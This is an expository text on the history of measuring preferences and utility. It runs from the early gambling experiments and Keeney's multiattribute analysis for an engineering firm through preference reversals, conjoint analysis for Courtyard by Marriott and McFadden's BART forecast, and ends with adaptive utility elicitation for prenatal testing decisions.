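The experimenters assigned a utility of −1 to losing 4 cents and +1 to winning 6 cents, then looked for the amounts with utilities of −3, +3, −5 and +5. Suppose they already know the loss with utility −3. One gamble yields either that loss or a prize d, and the other yields either a 4-cent loss or a 6-cent win. If a student is indifferent between the two, then u(d) − 3 = −1 + 1, so u(d) is 3. Almost every question offered a choice between two gambles. At Harvard the alternative to a gamble had been not to play, so a player who enjoyed rolling dice would have distorted his utility curve.

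With the simpler bets, students also stuck to their choices, so the experimenters could not define indifference as choosing each gamble half the time. Instead they looked for the point at which adding one cent to a prize reversed the choice, which gave upper and lower bounds for the utility curve. For the first student, the prize with utility 3 lay between 11 and 12 cents. He needed ten cents to go from a utility of −1 to +1, but only about five and a half more to go from +1 to +3.

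The method worked for 15 of the 19 students. Ten had curves that were convex for gains and concave for losses, two had the opposite pattern, and three had nearly straight lines. Ten students returned between a few days and several weeks later, and nine of them produced curves very similar to their first ones. This is good evidence of stability, but the second session used the same kind of gamble as the first, so it was an easier test than predicting choices between unfamiliar bets.

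Moscati observes that the experimenters used their knowledge of psychology to remove disturbances, so that students would behave as the theory required. They showed that utility can be measured under carefully arranged conditions with a few cents at stake. In a second experiment in 1955, Davidson and Suppes offered seven music students gambles on records of classical music. The students often preferred one record to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, perhaps because they found the records too similar. These circular choices were so common that even ranking the records was difficult.

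Suppes himself told a conference in 1961 that the experiments were "entirely too fragile" to support the claims people made for utility theory. He expected researchers in government and industry to start measuring utility for important decisions. Economists lost interest in the 1960s, but the new field of decision analysis took up the task.

### Twelve objectives for an engineering firm

Decision analysts use utilities to advise people, usually on choices with several conflicting objectives. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, surveyed applications that ranged from airport sites to medical treatment. For his doctorate, Ralph Keeney had questioned a nurse who ordered blood for Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts. The nurse had to weigh the risk of running short against the waste of letting blood expire.

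Keeney's most detailed example concerned a whole company, Woodward-Clyde Consultants. *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) describes his work for this group of engineering firms, which designed earth dams, helped to site nuclear power stations, and earned about 25 million dollars in fees in 1973. In 1972 the chairman had set up a committee to write a long-range plan with quantified objectives. The committee had drawn up twelve attributes, or measures on which outcomes differ, such as retained earnings as a percentage of fees, annual rises in base pay, and the number of academic degrees per professional.

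The committee gave each attribute a weight k and a value curve v running from 0 to 1, and added up the results:

v(x) = k₁v₁(x₁) + k₂v₂(x₂) + … + k₁₂v₁₂(x₁₂)

The weights summed to 1. The largest, 0.15, was for the range of services the firm offered, and retained earnings had a weight of 0.12. (Market researchers were fitting additive scores of this form to people's rankings of products.) For each attribute, the committee multiplied the weight by the gap in value between the present and desired states, then ranked the results to see where improvement mattered most.

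Keeney found four faults in this scheme:

1. The committee had chosen the weights without explicitly considering the ranges. Base pay had a weight of 0.09 for a range of annual rises from 0 to 20 per cent. If the range had been 0 to 5 per cent, going from the bottom to the top would have mattered less and the weight should have been lower. (Weighted rubrics for grading language models' answers can have the same fault.)
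2. It had estimated each value curve directly and separately from the others.
3. It had not asked about risk. A value function is enough to rank alternatives whose consequences are certain, as Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, explains, but the firm had to choose between policies with uncertain results.
4. A simple sum gave the committee no means of examining overlap among its objectives. If two attributes serve the same purpose, success on one makes success on the other less urgent.

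Even so, the directors thought the weighted list a big improvement on objectives that they had only discussed informally.

### Testing for independence

Keeney set out to replace the sum with a utility function that could handle risk and overlap. Ten or twelve attributes have too many combinations to ask about one by one, so he needed conditions under which he could treat the attributes separately and then combine them.

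The first condition is preferential independence. A pair of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest if a person's trade-offs between the two do not depend on the levels of the others. Keeney checked this with Keshavan Nair, a committee member and vice-president of one of the affiliated firms, and it sometimes failed. They considered splitting base pay into separate attributes for senior principals, for junior principals and associates, and for candidates for associate. But the amount of retained earnings it seemed reasonable to give up for the candidates' pay depended on the other groups' rises, because fairness required more for the candidates if the principals got large rises. Nair and Keeney therefore kept a single attribute for base pay and trusted the committee to bear fairness in mind.

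The other condition, utility independence, concerns risk. An attribute is utility independent of the rest if a person's preferences between gambles on it do not depend on the levels of the other attributes. Nair thought retained earnings of 2 per cent for certain were as good as an even chance of 0 or 8 per cent. If retained earnings are utility independent for him, he would give the same answer whether the retirement plan is thriving or failing.

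Checking these conditions exposed redundancies in the list. The committee dropped the ability to attract shareholders' investment, which other attributes already covered, and merged two attributes of the retirement plan. Ten remained. Keeney had proved that if retained earnings are utility independent of the other attributes, and the pair formed by retained earnings and any other attribute is preferentially independent of the rest, the utility function must take one of two forms. One is a weighted sum. The other is a product:

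1 + k·u(x) = (1 + k·k₁·u₁(x₁)) × (1 + k·k₂·u₂(x₂)) × … × (1 + k·k₁₀·u₁₀(x₁₀))

Every utility ranges from 0 to 1. The constants k₁ to k₁₀ scale the attributes, and k, which is nonzero and greater than −1, describes how the attributes interact. The utility function is additive if the ten scaling constants sum to 1 and multiplicative otherwise.

### Nair's answers

Keeney first measured a utility curve for each attribute. Nair's answer about 2 per cent put its utility at 0.5, halfway between those of 0 and 8 per cent. He also thought 4 per cent was as good as an even chance of 2 or 8, so its utility was 0.75. As a check, Keeney asked him to compare 4 per cent with a three-in-four chance of 8 and a one-in-four chance of 0. Nair was again indifferent, as his earlier answers implied.

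The next questions were about trade-offs without risk. In the first, Nair had to say how high retained earnings would need to be, with the retirement plan at its worst, to be as good as zero retained earnings with the plan at its best, if everything else stayed fixed. He said 3 per cent, which has a utility of 0.66 on his curve. The constant for the retirement plan was therefore 0.66 times the constant for retained earnings. Eight similar questions fixed the remaining ratios.

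A standard gamble then fixed the constants' absolute size. Keeney asked Nair to compare two options:

- Retained earnings are at their best, and everything else is at its worst.
- All ten attributes are at their best with probability π, and otherwise all are at their worst.

By the formula, the first option has a utility of k₁. The second has an expected utility of π. Nair was indifferent at π = 0.67, so k₁ was 0.67 and the retirement plan's constant was about 0.44. (He gave 0.67 when the levels were averages over three years. When they applied to a single year, he had said 0.75.)

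All ten constants came to 4.505, far above the 1 that a weighted sum requires. To find k, one sets every attribute to its best level, so that all the utilities are 1:

1 + k = (1 + k·k₁) × (1 + k·k₂) × … × (1 + k·k₁₀)

With ten constants summing to 4.505, the solution must lie between −1 and about −0.997. At that value, the attributes largely substitute for one another. With everything else at its worst, retained earnings at their best give a utility of 0.67. Bringing the retirement plan to its best as well raises this to about 0.82, while simple addition would give 1.11. Keeney called this complementarity, although economists would usually call such attributes substitutes. The committee explained that with high earnings, the firm could "take care of" its other objectives. Its members felt this less strongly over longer periods, since the firm could make up for one bad year more easily than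 for five.

### What the firm used it for

Nair repeated the interview with the other committee members, and after small changes they agreed on a function. The firm's officers used it mainly to find out where they disagreed and to discuss policy, and they still made the decisions themselves. They could also use it to compare ways of dividing fees between salaries, bonuses, retained earnings and training. When the group reorganised in 1974 into one company with five regional divisions, many directors informally considered whether the change would improve performance on the listed attributes.

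One participant told Keeney that he had made such trade-offs all his life, but the process had "always been somewhat fuzzy". The firm also set up a group to bring decision analysis into its own consulting. These reports of satisfaction come from people who had invested time in the method, and Keeney himself later worked for the firm, according to the title page of Bell, Keeney and Raiffa's *Conflicting Objectives in Decisions*. His survey includes a more direct check from another field. Twenty US Air Force pilots answered questions about the safety of landing with different cloud ceilings, visibility and remaining fuel. Each then chose the better of two situations in forty pairs, and the researchers judged that the choices matched the fitted functions satisfactorily. Keeney described consistency checks at Woodward-Clyde, but no comparison of this kind.

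### Preference reversals

All these methods assume that a person has stable utilities and that different ways of asking about them will give the same answer. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs of bets that had nearly the same average payoff. In one pair, the "P bet" offered a 99 per cent chance of winning 4 dollars and a 1 per cent chance of losing 1 dollar, for an average payoff of 3.95 dollars. The "$ bet" offered a 33 per cent chance of winning 16 dollars and a 67 per cent chance of losing 2 dollars, for an average payoff of 3.94 dollars.

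Participants first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they priced each bet separately. Under expected utility theory, someone who prefers the P bet should also demand more money to part with it. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic predicted that many people would choose the P bet but put a higher price on the $ bet. The table gives the share of choices that the later prices contradicted.

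| Experiment | After choosing the P bet | After choosing the $ bet |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, selling prices, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, buying prices, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, selling prices, real bets | 56% | 11% |

In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students reversed every time they had chosen a P bet. They rated the strength of their preferences at almost 3 on average on a scale from 1 to 4, so they had not chosen casually. The second experiment is weaker evidence against the theory because it used buying prices. A buyer pays the price whatever the outcome, so, unlike with selling prices, a person with suitably curved utilities can consistently prefer one bet and offer more for the other.

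For the third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic used a method for eliciting honest prices that Becker (1964) had published with Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak. The participant names the lowest price at which he would sell a bet, and the experimenter then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the price, the participant sells at the offered amount. Otherwise he plays the bet. He does best to name exactly what the bet is worth to him, because a higher price can make him miss a good offer and a lower one can make him sell for too little. The students made every choice and named every price three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and played for up to 8 dollars. Eleven of the 14 still made at least one of the predicted reversals.

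Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether these reversals could be mistakes by people with a single underlying preference. They assumed that some proportion p of true preferences favoured the P bet in both tasks, and that people sometimes gave the wrong answer. In all three experiments, fitting the data would have required p × (1 − p) to exceed 0.25, which is impossible.

They concluded that people use different procedures for the two tasks. To price an attractive bet, people start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, usually too little. This inflates the price of the $ bet, which has a modest chance of winning. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. In the second experiment, making the $ bet's prize larger relative to the P bet's raised the share of people who priced the $ bet higher but had practically no effect on choices. Differences in the possible losses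 affected choices but not prices.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's later study, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found similar reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, so inexperience with betting cannot fully explain them. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) also found that people's order of preference changed with how they were asked. Under certain conditions, though, they could describe both prices and ratings of attractiveness with the same utilities and subjective probabilities, which people multiplied when they set a price and added when they gave a rating. A person may therefore have stable utilities and still give conflicting answers. To recover those utilities, a researcher has to know how the person combines them with probabilities in each task.

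Standard gambles have a similar weakness. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, which holds that people regularly distort probabilities when they choose. If Nair treated a 67 per cent chance as though it were 60 per cent, his answer means that k₁ was 0.60. The other constants then shrink in proportion, and their sum drops to about 4.0. Errors of this size would change how some policies compare, but a weighted sum would still not fit his answers, and the attributes would still look like close substitutes.

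### Elicitation as help with thinking

Decision analysts can accept most of this evidence because they use expected utility theory to improve decisions and do not need it to describe how people decide unaided. They treat conflicting answers as a reason to help people. On this view, an interview records preferences and also gives people a chance to work out what they want and notice contradictions.

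In 1972, for example, the firm had set its ideal average for formal training at 2.25, counting a bachelor's degree as 1, a master's as 2 and a doctorate as 3. Keeney and Nair then listed the mixtures of staff that would produce each average. If a quarter of the professionals had only a bachelor's degree, at least half would need doctorates to reach 2.25. Nair lowered the ideal to 2.1. The earlier figure is hard to regard as his real preference, since nobody had worked out what mix of staff it would require.

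People may also need help identifying their objectives. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite research in which individuals often chose poorly because they relied on objectives they would not have considered the most important on reflection, and in which firms judged strategies by too few criteria.

The interviews at the end of Lichtenstein and Slovic's third experiment give the reply some support. Lichtenstein and Slovic explained the inconsistency to the 11 students who had made reversals, and six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion. The experimenter described to some of the others how they could be exploited. Suppose a student values the $ bet at 7 dollars and the P bet at 4 dollars, but prefers to play the P bet. The experimenter sells him the $ bet for 7 dollars, swaps it for the P bet and buys that back for 4. The student has lost 3 dollars without playing either bet,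 and the experimenter can start again. Three more students changed an answer after hearing this. The last two refused, insisting that their answers reflected their true feelings. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought such people need not be irrational, since rough methods of pricing save effort and few situations in life are designed to exploit them.

However, the experimenter's comments had become increasingly directive when a student held out. A decision analyst who points out contradictions may also influence how a client resolves them. A student who chose the P bet but put a higher price on the $ bet can become consistent by changing either the choice or the price. Expected utility theory requires one of these changes but gives no reason to prefer either.

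## Conjoint analysis and the design of Courtyard by Marriott

Keeney asked Nair about one or two attributes at a time and then calculated the utility of a whole policy. In conjoint analysis, which marketing researchers developed around 1970, people instead judge whole products, and the analyst works out how much each attribute contributed to their judgments. The contribution of one level of an attribute, such as a price of 50 dollars, is called its part-worth.

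Green, Krieger and Wind (2001), in *Thirty Years of Conjoint Analysis*, explain that a marketing study may involve hundreds or even thousands of people, so the questions have to be simple and routine. An interview as long as Nair's would be impractical. Shoppers are also used to choosing between whole products, but few have worked out how many dollars a hotel pool is worth to them. Decision analysts asked about separate attributes because people who evaluate complicated alternatives often contradict themselves and fall back on simplistic strategies, as Winterfeldt and Fischer (1973) warned in *Multi-Attribute Utility Theory*. Conjoint analysts have to keep their product descriptions short enough to avoid this problem.

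### How a ranking can yield an interval scale

In 1964 Luce, who had proposed the choice axiom five years earlier, and the statistician John Tukey published the theory behind conjoint analysis. The economist Gérard Debreu had reached it independently in 1960. Thurstone had inferred distances from disagreement between judges, and von Neumann and Morgenstern had inferred them from choices under risk. Luce and Tukey showed that trade-offs between attributes can also determine distances, even if a person only says which combinations are better, worse or equally good.

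Suppose a hotel guest thinks a room at 70 dollars with breakfast is as good as one at 54 dollars without. She also thinks 54 dollars with breakfast is as good as 40 dollars without. Each price cut makes up for losing breakfast, so the cut from 70 to 54 dollars is worth as much to her as the cut from 54 to 40. Repeating the question at each new price divides the price range into steps of equal utility. An extra she values less than breakfast would give finer steps.

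This works only if her preferences meet certain conditions:

- She can rank all the combinations without going round in circles.
- Her preferences on one attribute do not depend on the other. If she prefers paying 50 dollars to 60 without breakfast, she must also prefer it with breakfast.
- Her trade-offs fit together. Suppose she prefers a 50-dollar hotel with a breakfast room to a 60-dollar hotel with a full restaurant, and a 60-dollar hotel with no food to a 70-dollar hotel with a breakfast room. Adding up these trade-offs, she must prefer a 50-dollar hotel with no food to a 70-dollar hotel with a full restaurant.
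- Some change in one attribute can exactly offset any change in the other, and a finite number of equal steps can cover any difference.

Luce and Tukey proved that each attribute then has a function f such that the sum

F(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

puts all the combinations in the person's order. The functions are interval scales with a shared unit, so one can compare a step in price with a step in food service. Winterfeldt and Fischer point out that the sum need not predict choices between gambles.

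### Fitting part-worths

Market researchers can offer only a few levels of each attribute, and people make mistakes in their answers. In the late 1960s Paul Green, Vithala Rao and their colleagues began experimenting with Monanova, a program that searched for the part-worths whose sums came closest to reproducing a person's ranking. In 1971 Green and Rao published the first article on conjoint analysis to appear in a marketing journal. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *It's Not Easy Being Paul Green*, Green's first commercial client was Bissell, a maker of cleaning equipment that wanted a new product container.

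A small invented example shows how the fitting works. A guest ranks nine hotels that differ only in price and food:

| Price per night | No food | Breakfast room | Full restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 6th | 2nd | 1st |
| $60 | 8th | 4th | 3rd |
| $70 | 9th | 7th | 5th |

Give the top hotel 9 points, the next 8, and so on down to 1. The three hotels at 50 dollars then average 7 points, those at 60 dollars 5, and those at 70 dollars 3. The averages for food are 2.3 for none, 5.7 for a breakfast room and 7 for a full restaurant. Setting the worst level of each attribute to zero gives the part-worths:

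- Price: 4 for $50, 2 for $60, 0 for $70.
- Food: 4.7 for a full restaurant, 3.3 for a breakfast room, 0 for none.

The best hotel scores 4 + 4.7 = 8.7, the next 4 + 3.3 = 7.3, and the sums put all nine in the guest's order. They can also be used to predict her preferences among hotels she has not seen. If 55 dollars has a part-worth of 3, halfway between its neighbours, a hotel at that price with a full restaurant scores 7.7. She should therefore be willing to pay 5 dollars more for a restaurant instead of a breakfast room, but not 10.

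The points treat neighbouring places in the ranking as equally far apart. Even without this assumption, which Monanova did not use, the ranking limits the possible part-worths. The guest prefers the 6th hotel to the 7th, so saving 20 dollars is worth more to them than a breakfast room. They prefer the 7th to the 8th, so a breakfast room is worth more than the saving from 70 to 60 dollars. Users soon found that fitting ratings with ordinary regression worked about as well. Respondents typically sorted cards describing the products and then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to buy each one.

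With more attributes, nobody can judge every combination. Green and colleagues describe a study of credit cards with 12 attributes, including the annual fee, cash rebates and baggage insurance. The attributes had 35 levels in total, which makes 186,624 possible cards. An additive model requires estimating only 23 differences between levels (35 minus 12), plus a constant. The researchers chose 64 cards in which the attributes varied independently, and each respondent considered eight. Using so few cards depends on the additive assumption. If a discount on the airport limousine makes rental car insurance less useful, part-worths for the two services cannot represent that effect.

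### Designing a hotel chain

In the early 1980s Marriott wanted a chain for business travellers who did not need many of the features of its expensive hotels. It hired Green and his colleague Yoram Wind to survey business and other travellers. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the aim was to attract new customers without taking business from Marriott's existing hotels.

The study covered price and seven groups of features: the building's exterior, room decor, food, lounges, general services, leisure facilities and security. Within these groups the analysts defined about 50 attributes with 160 levels in total. Even with only two levels each, 50 attributes would allow more than a thousand trillion possible hotels. Green and colleagues believe it was the largest conjoint study ever undertaken in terms of the number of attributes and levels.

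Nobody could weigh 50 features on one card, so the analysts used a hybrid method with two easier tasks. People first rate the levels of each attribute separately and say how important each attribute is, much as Woodward-Clyde's committee had done. They then judge a small selection of whole products, and the analyst uses these judgments mainly to correct the stated importances. The Marriott study also included an early form of choice-based conjoint analysis. The analysts showed people pictures and three-dimensional models, and they furnished experimental rooms and systematically varied the decor.

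They then entered the part-worths into a simulator. The simplest simulators add up each respondent's part-worths for every competing hotel, assume that the respondent chooses the hotel with the highest total, and count the choices. A company can change the price or remove the lounge in the simulator and see how its market share would change. It can also see which hotels its new customers would otherwise have chosen, which mattered to Marriott.

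Wind, Green and colleagues (1989) report in *Courtyard by Marriott* that the study guided the choice of customers, the positioning of the services and the physical layout of the hotels. Marriott followed almost all the design recommendations, tried the hotels in test markets and then opened them nationally. The chain grew from three hotels in 1983 to more than 300 in 1990, with over 15,000 employees, and to about 450 by 2001.

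Marriott evidently found the results useful, since it went on to design other products in the same way. But the chain's growth is weak evidence that the part-worths were accurate, because Marriott's reputation, its hotel sites and the demand for mid-priced hotels would also have helped a somewhat different design. Green and Wind were also assessing their own work when they called the study a success. A better test is to compare a numerical forecast with what people later did.

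### McFadden's forecast for BART

The economist Daniel McFadden made such a forecast for Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), a railway then under construction around San Francisco. Transport planners usually relied on gravity models, which predicted the traffic between two zones from their sizes and the travel time between them. These models could predict little about an entirely new way of travelling. McFadden recalls in Access Magazine (2002) that in 1971 he proposed modelling individual travellers' choices instead.

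His theory gives each option i a utility

Uᵢ = Vᵢ + εᵢ

where V depends on attributes that the researcher can measure, such as cost and travel time, and ε stands for everything else. A traveller picks the option with the highest U. McFadden drew on Thurstone and Luce but changed the meaning of the random part. Thurstone's theory described one judge whose impressions waver, while McFadden started from a population with varied tastes. Each traveller may know exactly what he wants, and the choice looks random only because the researcher cannot see all his reasons.

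If the ε of each option independently follows the same Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing option i is

P(i) = e^Vᵢ / (e^V₁ + e^V₂ + … + e^Vₙ)

This is the multinomial logit formula. With two options it becomes the Bradley–Terry model, but V now comes from attributes, so the researcher can score an option before it exists. Suppose that data on car and bus trips give

V = −0.5 × cost in dollars − 0.04 × minutes

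The ratio of the two coefficients puts the value of a minute at 8 cents. A 30-minute car trip that costs 3 dollars has V = −2.7, and a 60-minute bus trip that costs 1 dollar has V = −2.9, so 55 per cent of travellers drive. A new 50-minute train trip that costs 2 dollars has V = −3.0. With the train added, the formula predicts 39 per cent for the car, 32 per cent for the bus and 29 per cent for the train.

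McFadden's team surveyed commuters in 1972, carried out a larger survey in 1973, and interviewed the same people again in 1975, when BART was running. The official forecast of 1973 gave BART about 15 per cent of journeys to work. McFadden blames a loose use of gravity models and some boosterism. His own results were much closer:

| Journey to work | McFadden's forecast | Actual share in 1975 | Error in percentage points |
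|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 |

McFadden admits that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". It overestimated how far people would walk to public transport, and so underestimated the importance of reaching BART by car or bus. It also predicted too many bus passengers, and the logit formula may have contributed to that error. In the invented example, the train takes the same proportion of travellers from the car as from the bus, as Luce's axiom requires, but a real railway probably takes a larger proportion from the bus. The forecast was still a severe test of the model, because the commuters in the study had not yet used the new service. The near-perfect figure for BART makes the model look more accurate than the other rows do.

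### Choices, adaptive questions and individual estimates

Marketing researchers adopted McFadden's model within a few years. In choice-based conjoint analysis, a person sees two or more competing products and picks one, and the analyst fits part-worths with the logit formula. Picking a product is closer to what a shopper does than rating cards one at a time. Lichtenstein and Slovic's preference reversals give another reason to ask for choices, since people who price or rate options may rank them differently when they choose. In 1983 Jordan Louviere and George Woodworth developed experimental designs for these choice tasks.

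Choices are demanding to collect. Green and colleagues note that a respondent may face ten or more sets, each with eight or more brands. A choice also shows only which product the respondent preferred, not how strongly.

Richard Johnson tried to reduce the burden on respondents with a questionnaire that adapts to their answers. Respondents had struggled with his earlier tables, which showed two attributes at a time, according to *A short history of conjoint analysis* in Quirk's. In 1985 his company, Sawtooth Software, released a program for personal computers called Adaptive Conjoint Analysis. It first asks how desirable each attribute's levels are and how important the attributes are. It then shows pairs of partial products, usually described by two or three attributes, and asks which the person prefers and how strongly. Earlier answers determine the later pairs, so the program can avoid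 questions with obvious answers. Decision theorists later chose questions by calculating the value of the information. By 2001 Adaptive Conjoint Analysis was the most widely used commercial conjoint program.

A dozen choices are rarely enough to estimate one person's part-worths, so analysts at first combined everyone's answers. The combined estimates can be misleading because they hide differences between people. If half the guests would pay for a pool and the other half would pay to avoid the noise, the average part-worth may be close to zero, even though a hotel with a pool could do very well with the first group.

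In the mid-1990s Greg Allenby and others introduced hierarchical Bayesian models, which estimate the individuals and the population together. The model assumes that people's part-worths follow a distribution, often a normal one, around a population average. In a simplified case with one part-worth, the estimate for a person is

estimate = w × (value from own answers) + (1 − w) × (population average)

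with

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ² is the variance of the part-worth between people, and s² is the error variance of the value from the person's own answers. Suppose the population average and τ² are both 1. One guest's answers suggest a part-worth of 3 for a pool, but they are erratic, so s² is also 3. Then w is 0.25 and the estimate is 1.5. Another guest's answers also suggest 3, but they are more consistent, so s² is only one third. Then w is 0.75 and the estimate is 2.5. In practice the program also has to estimate the average and the variances from everybody's choices.

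This lets an analyst learn about an individual from a short questionnaire by also using other people's answers. The individual's estimate is most likely to be too close to the average when that person has unusual tastes and gave few or erratic answers.

### How well do hypothetical choices predict real ones?

Respondents in a conjoint study do not have to pay for what they choose, so they may exaggerate their interest in a new product. If they add 10 points to their stated chance of buying the product on each card, the part-worths stay the same, because they depend only on differences between cards. The company could still find the best design, but its sales forecast would be too high. If respondents give price too little weight because the money is imaginary, the part-worths themselves are wrong, and the company may build something too expensive.

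Green and colleagues directly compare one forecast with its outcome. In 1992 New York and New Jersey were planning E-ZPass, a system that collects road tolls from an electronic tag on the windscreen. More than 3,000 people took part in a conjoint study with seven attributes, including the price of the tag and the number of special lanes. Each received a video that explained the system in 11 minutes. The analysts forecast that 49 per cent would eventually use E-ZPass, and seven years later 44 per cent were using it.

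That is impressively close for a product that drivers had never tried, and it suggests that hypothetical answers can be informative. However, the forecast had no fixed date, and Green and colleagues expected use to rise above 49 per cent later. The video may also have made respondents better informed than ordinary drivers. Most importantly, this is a single case from researchers who had promoted the method for decades, so it is weak evidence of the usual size of the error.

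Data on real behaviour have gaps too. McFadden's surveys could record how commuters travelled before BART, but not how they would respond to walking to one of its stations. He concluded that asking people about carefully structured hypothetical choices helps to forecast demand for new products, since it shows how people perceive those products. He also warned in Access Magazine that perceptions depend on context. Drivers, for example, respond more to a parking charge than to the falling value of their car. A conjoint card that lists both costs side by side could therefore make people weigh them more evenly than they do when deciding whether to drive.

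## Programs that ask for preferences, and the prenatal testing study

Marriott's marketing analysts could tolerate some errors about individual guests because the company was designing only one hotel chain, but a program that gives personal advice has to get each user's preferences approximately right. In the 1990s, artificial intelligence researchers building such programs, particularly for medicine, found that users could not sit through an interview like Nair's.

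Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues (1998), in *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem*, explain that a program that recommends a medical test needs both probabilities and utilities. Its designers can obtain the probabilities once, from experts or data, and use them for every patient, but each patient has her own utilities, and asking for them is slow. Chajewska and Koller (2000), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, report that interviewers in one study of prenatal testing covered about ten outcomes an hour. Practitioners also told Chajewska and Koller that people give many more inconsistent answers after the first few questions, as they get tired.

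Planning programs also needed utilities, but to choose among plans that reach the same goal. Early planners searched for a series of actions that would reach a goal, and a plan either reached it or didn't. But a traveller who wants to be in Boston by Friday has hundreds of ways to get there, and the goal alone doesn't show whether she would pay 80 dollars more to avoid changing planes.

### The Automated Travel Assistant

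In 1997 Greg Linden, Steve Hanks and Neal Lesh published an early answer to this problem, a program called the Automated Travel Assistant, which skipped the interview. The traveller entered little more than the cities and dates, and the program showed her a few flights, including extremes such as the cheapest. She criticised them, and the program revised its model of her preferences and offered new flights.

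Suppose the program starts by adding 50 dollars to the fare for each stop and puts the flight with the lowest total first. A one-stop flight at 6 a.m. for 300 dollars totals 350, so it ranks above a nonstop flight at 10 a.m. for 380. The traveller complains that 6 a.m. is too early. The program adds a penalty of 100 dollars for early departures, and the nonstop flight moves to the top. The size of the penalty is a guess. If it is too large, the traveller may see an expensive flight next and complain about the price, and the program can then reduce the penalty.

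This approach suits people who do not know what they want until they see what is available. However, a traveller's complaints are an unsystematic way to collect information. She may settle for a flight without ever seeing a better one, and the method does not calculate whether another round would be worth her time. Linden and his colleagues also assumed that preferences for separate attributes add up, and that the traveller knows exactly what she will get if she chooses a flight. The second assumption does not hold for patients choosing a medical test, who do not know exactly what will result from their choice.

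### Choosing a prenatal test

In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (2000), Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr at Stanford considered the choices facing pregnant women who could be tested for Down's syndrome. A woman could have chorionic villus sampling, amniocentesis or neither. Both tests increased the risk of miscarriage. Chorionic villus sampling carried the higher risk, but doctors could do it earlier and, according to the researchers, it was more accurate. After a test, the woman had to decide whether to continue the pregnancy.

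The best testing plan for a pregnant woman depends on how she feels about each possible outcome. *Preferences of women facing a prenatal diagnostic choice* distinguishes short-term consequences, such as when she might lose the pregnancy, from long-term ones, such as whether she would later have another child. Instead of asking about these preferences, doctors had often applied one utility function to everyone, which led to the advice that all women over 35 should have a test. Chajewska and colleagues thought such advice was rarely right for every woman.

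They described an outcome by five attributes:

- the test, if any (three possibilities)
- whether the fetus has Down's syndrome (two)
- whether the pregnancy ends in miscarriage, in termination or in neither (three)
- whether the woman has accurate, inaccurate or no knowledge of the fetus's condition (three)
- whether she later has a successful pregnancy (two)

This makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 combinations. Some are impossible or very unlikely, but more than 70 remain.

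Nobody could ask a patient about all of these, so the researchers started from a prior, a probability distribution over the utility functions that a new patient might have. They estimated it from interviews that the health researcher Miriam Kuppermann and her colleagues had conducted with earlier patients in San Francisco. Of 70 women, 51 had completed the interview, which covered 22 outcomes.

Chajewska and Koller describe how to learn a detailed prior from data like these. They assume that the population consists of several types of people, and that each type's utilities follow normal distributions around that type's averages. The best models for the 51 women had three types, but the database was too small to establish that these types exist. To test the interviewing program, the researchers used a much cruder prior with one type and no correlations, so a woman's answer about one outcome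 did not affect the program's estimate of her utility for any other.

### The value of a question

The program asked standard-gamble questions with one fixed probability each, so a woman's answer showed only whether the outcome's utility was above or below that probability. The program could then ask about a different outcome instead of adjusting the probability towards her point of indifference.

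To choose a question, the program calculated its value of information, which is the expected improvement in the decision from asking it:

value = P(yes) × EU(best plan after yes) + P(no) × EU(best plan after no) − EU(best plan now)

EU stands for expected utility. A question has value only if at least one answer would change the plan.

A simpler, invented decision shows the calculation. A patient can have an operation, with a 90 per cent chance of full health and a 10 per cent chance of death, or take a medicine, which leaves half of patients fully healthy and the other half with a limp. Let full health have utility 1, death 0 and the limp u. The expected utilities are

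operation = 0.9

medicine = 0.5 + 0.5u

Suppose that earlier patients' values of u were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The average is 0.75, which gives the medicine an expected utility of 0.875. Without asking anything, the program should recommend the operation.

Now it asks whether the patient would rather have the limp for certain than a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of full health and a 20 per cent chance of death. There is a 40 per cent chance that she says yes. Her u then lies between 0.8 and 1, with an average of 0.9, so the medicine is worth 0.95. If she says no, the operation remains the better choice at 0.9. The expected utility after the question is

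0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.92

and the value of the question is 0.92 − 0.9 = 0.02. Other probabilities in the gamble give less:

| Is u at least … | Chance of yes | Best plan after yes | Best plan after no | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 80% | either, 0.900 | operation, 0.900 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 60% | medicine, 0.925 | operation, 0.900 | 0.015 |
| 0.8 | 40% | medicine, 0.950 | operation, 0.900 | 0.020 |
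| 0.9 | 20% | medicine, 0.975 | operation, 0.900 | 0.015 |

The best question is at 0.8, where the two treatments are equally good. Chajewska and colleagues proved that the most valuable question about an outcome is always at a point where two plans tie. The program therefore had to check only a limited number of gambles for each outcome, instead of every probability between 0 and 1.

The full procedure repeats three steps:

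1. Find the best plan, using the average of each uncertain utility. (The average is sufficient because expected utility is linear in the utilities.)
2. Draw many possible utility functions from the current distribution. For each one, work out how much the patient would lose by following this plan instead of the one that is best for her. If the average loss is below a chosen threshold, stop and recommend the plan.
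3. Otherwise, ask the most valuable question, rule out the utilities that conflict with the answer, and return to step 1.

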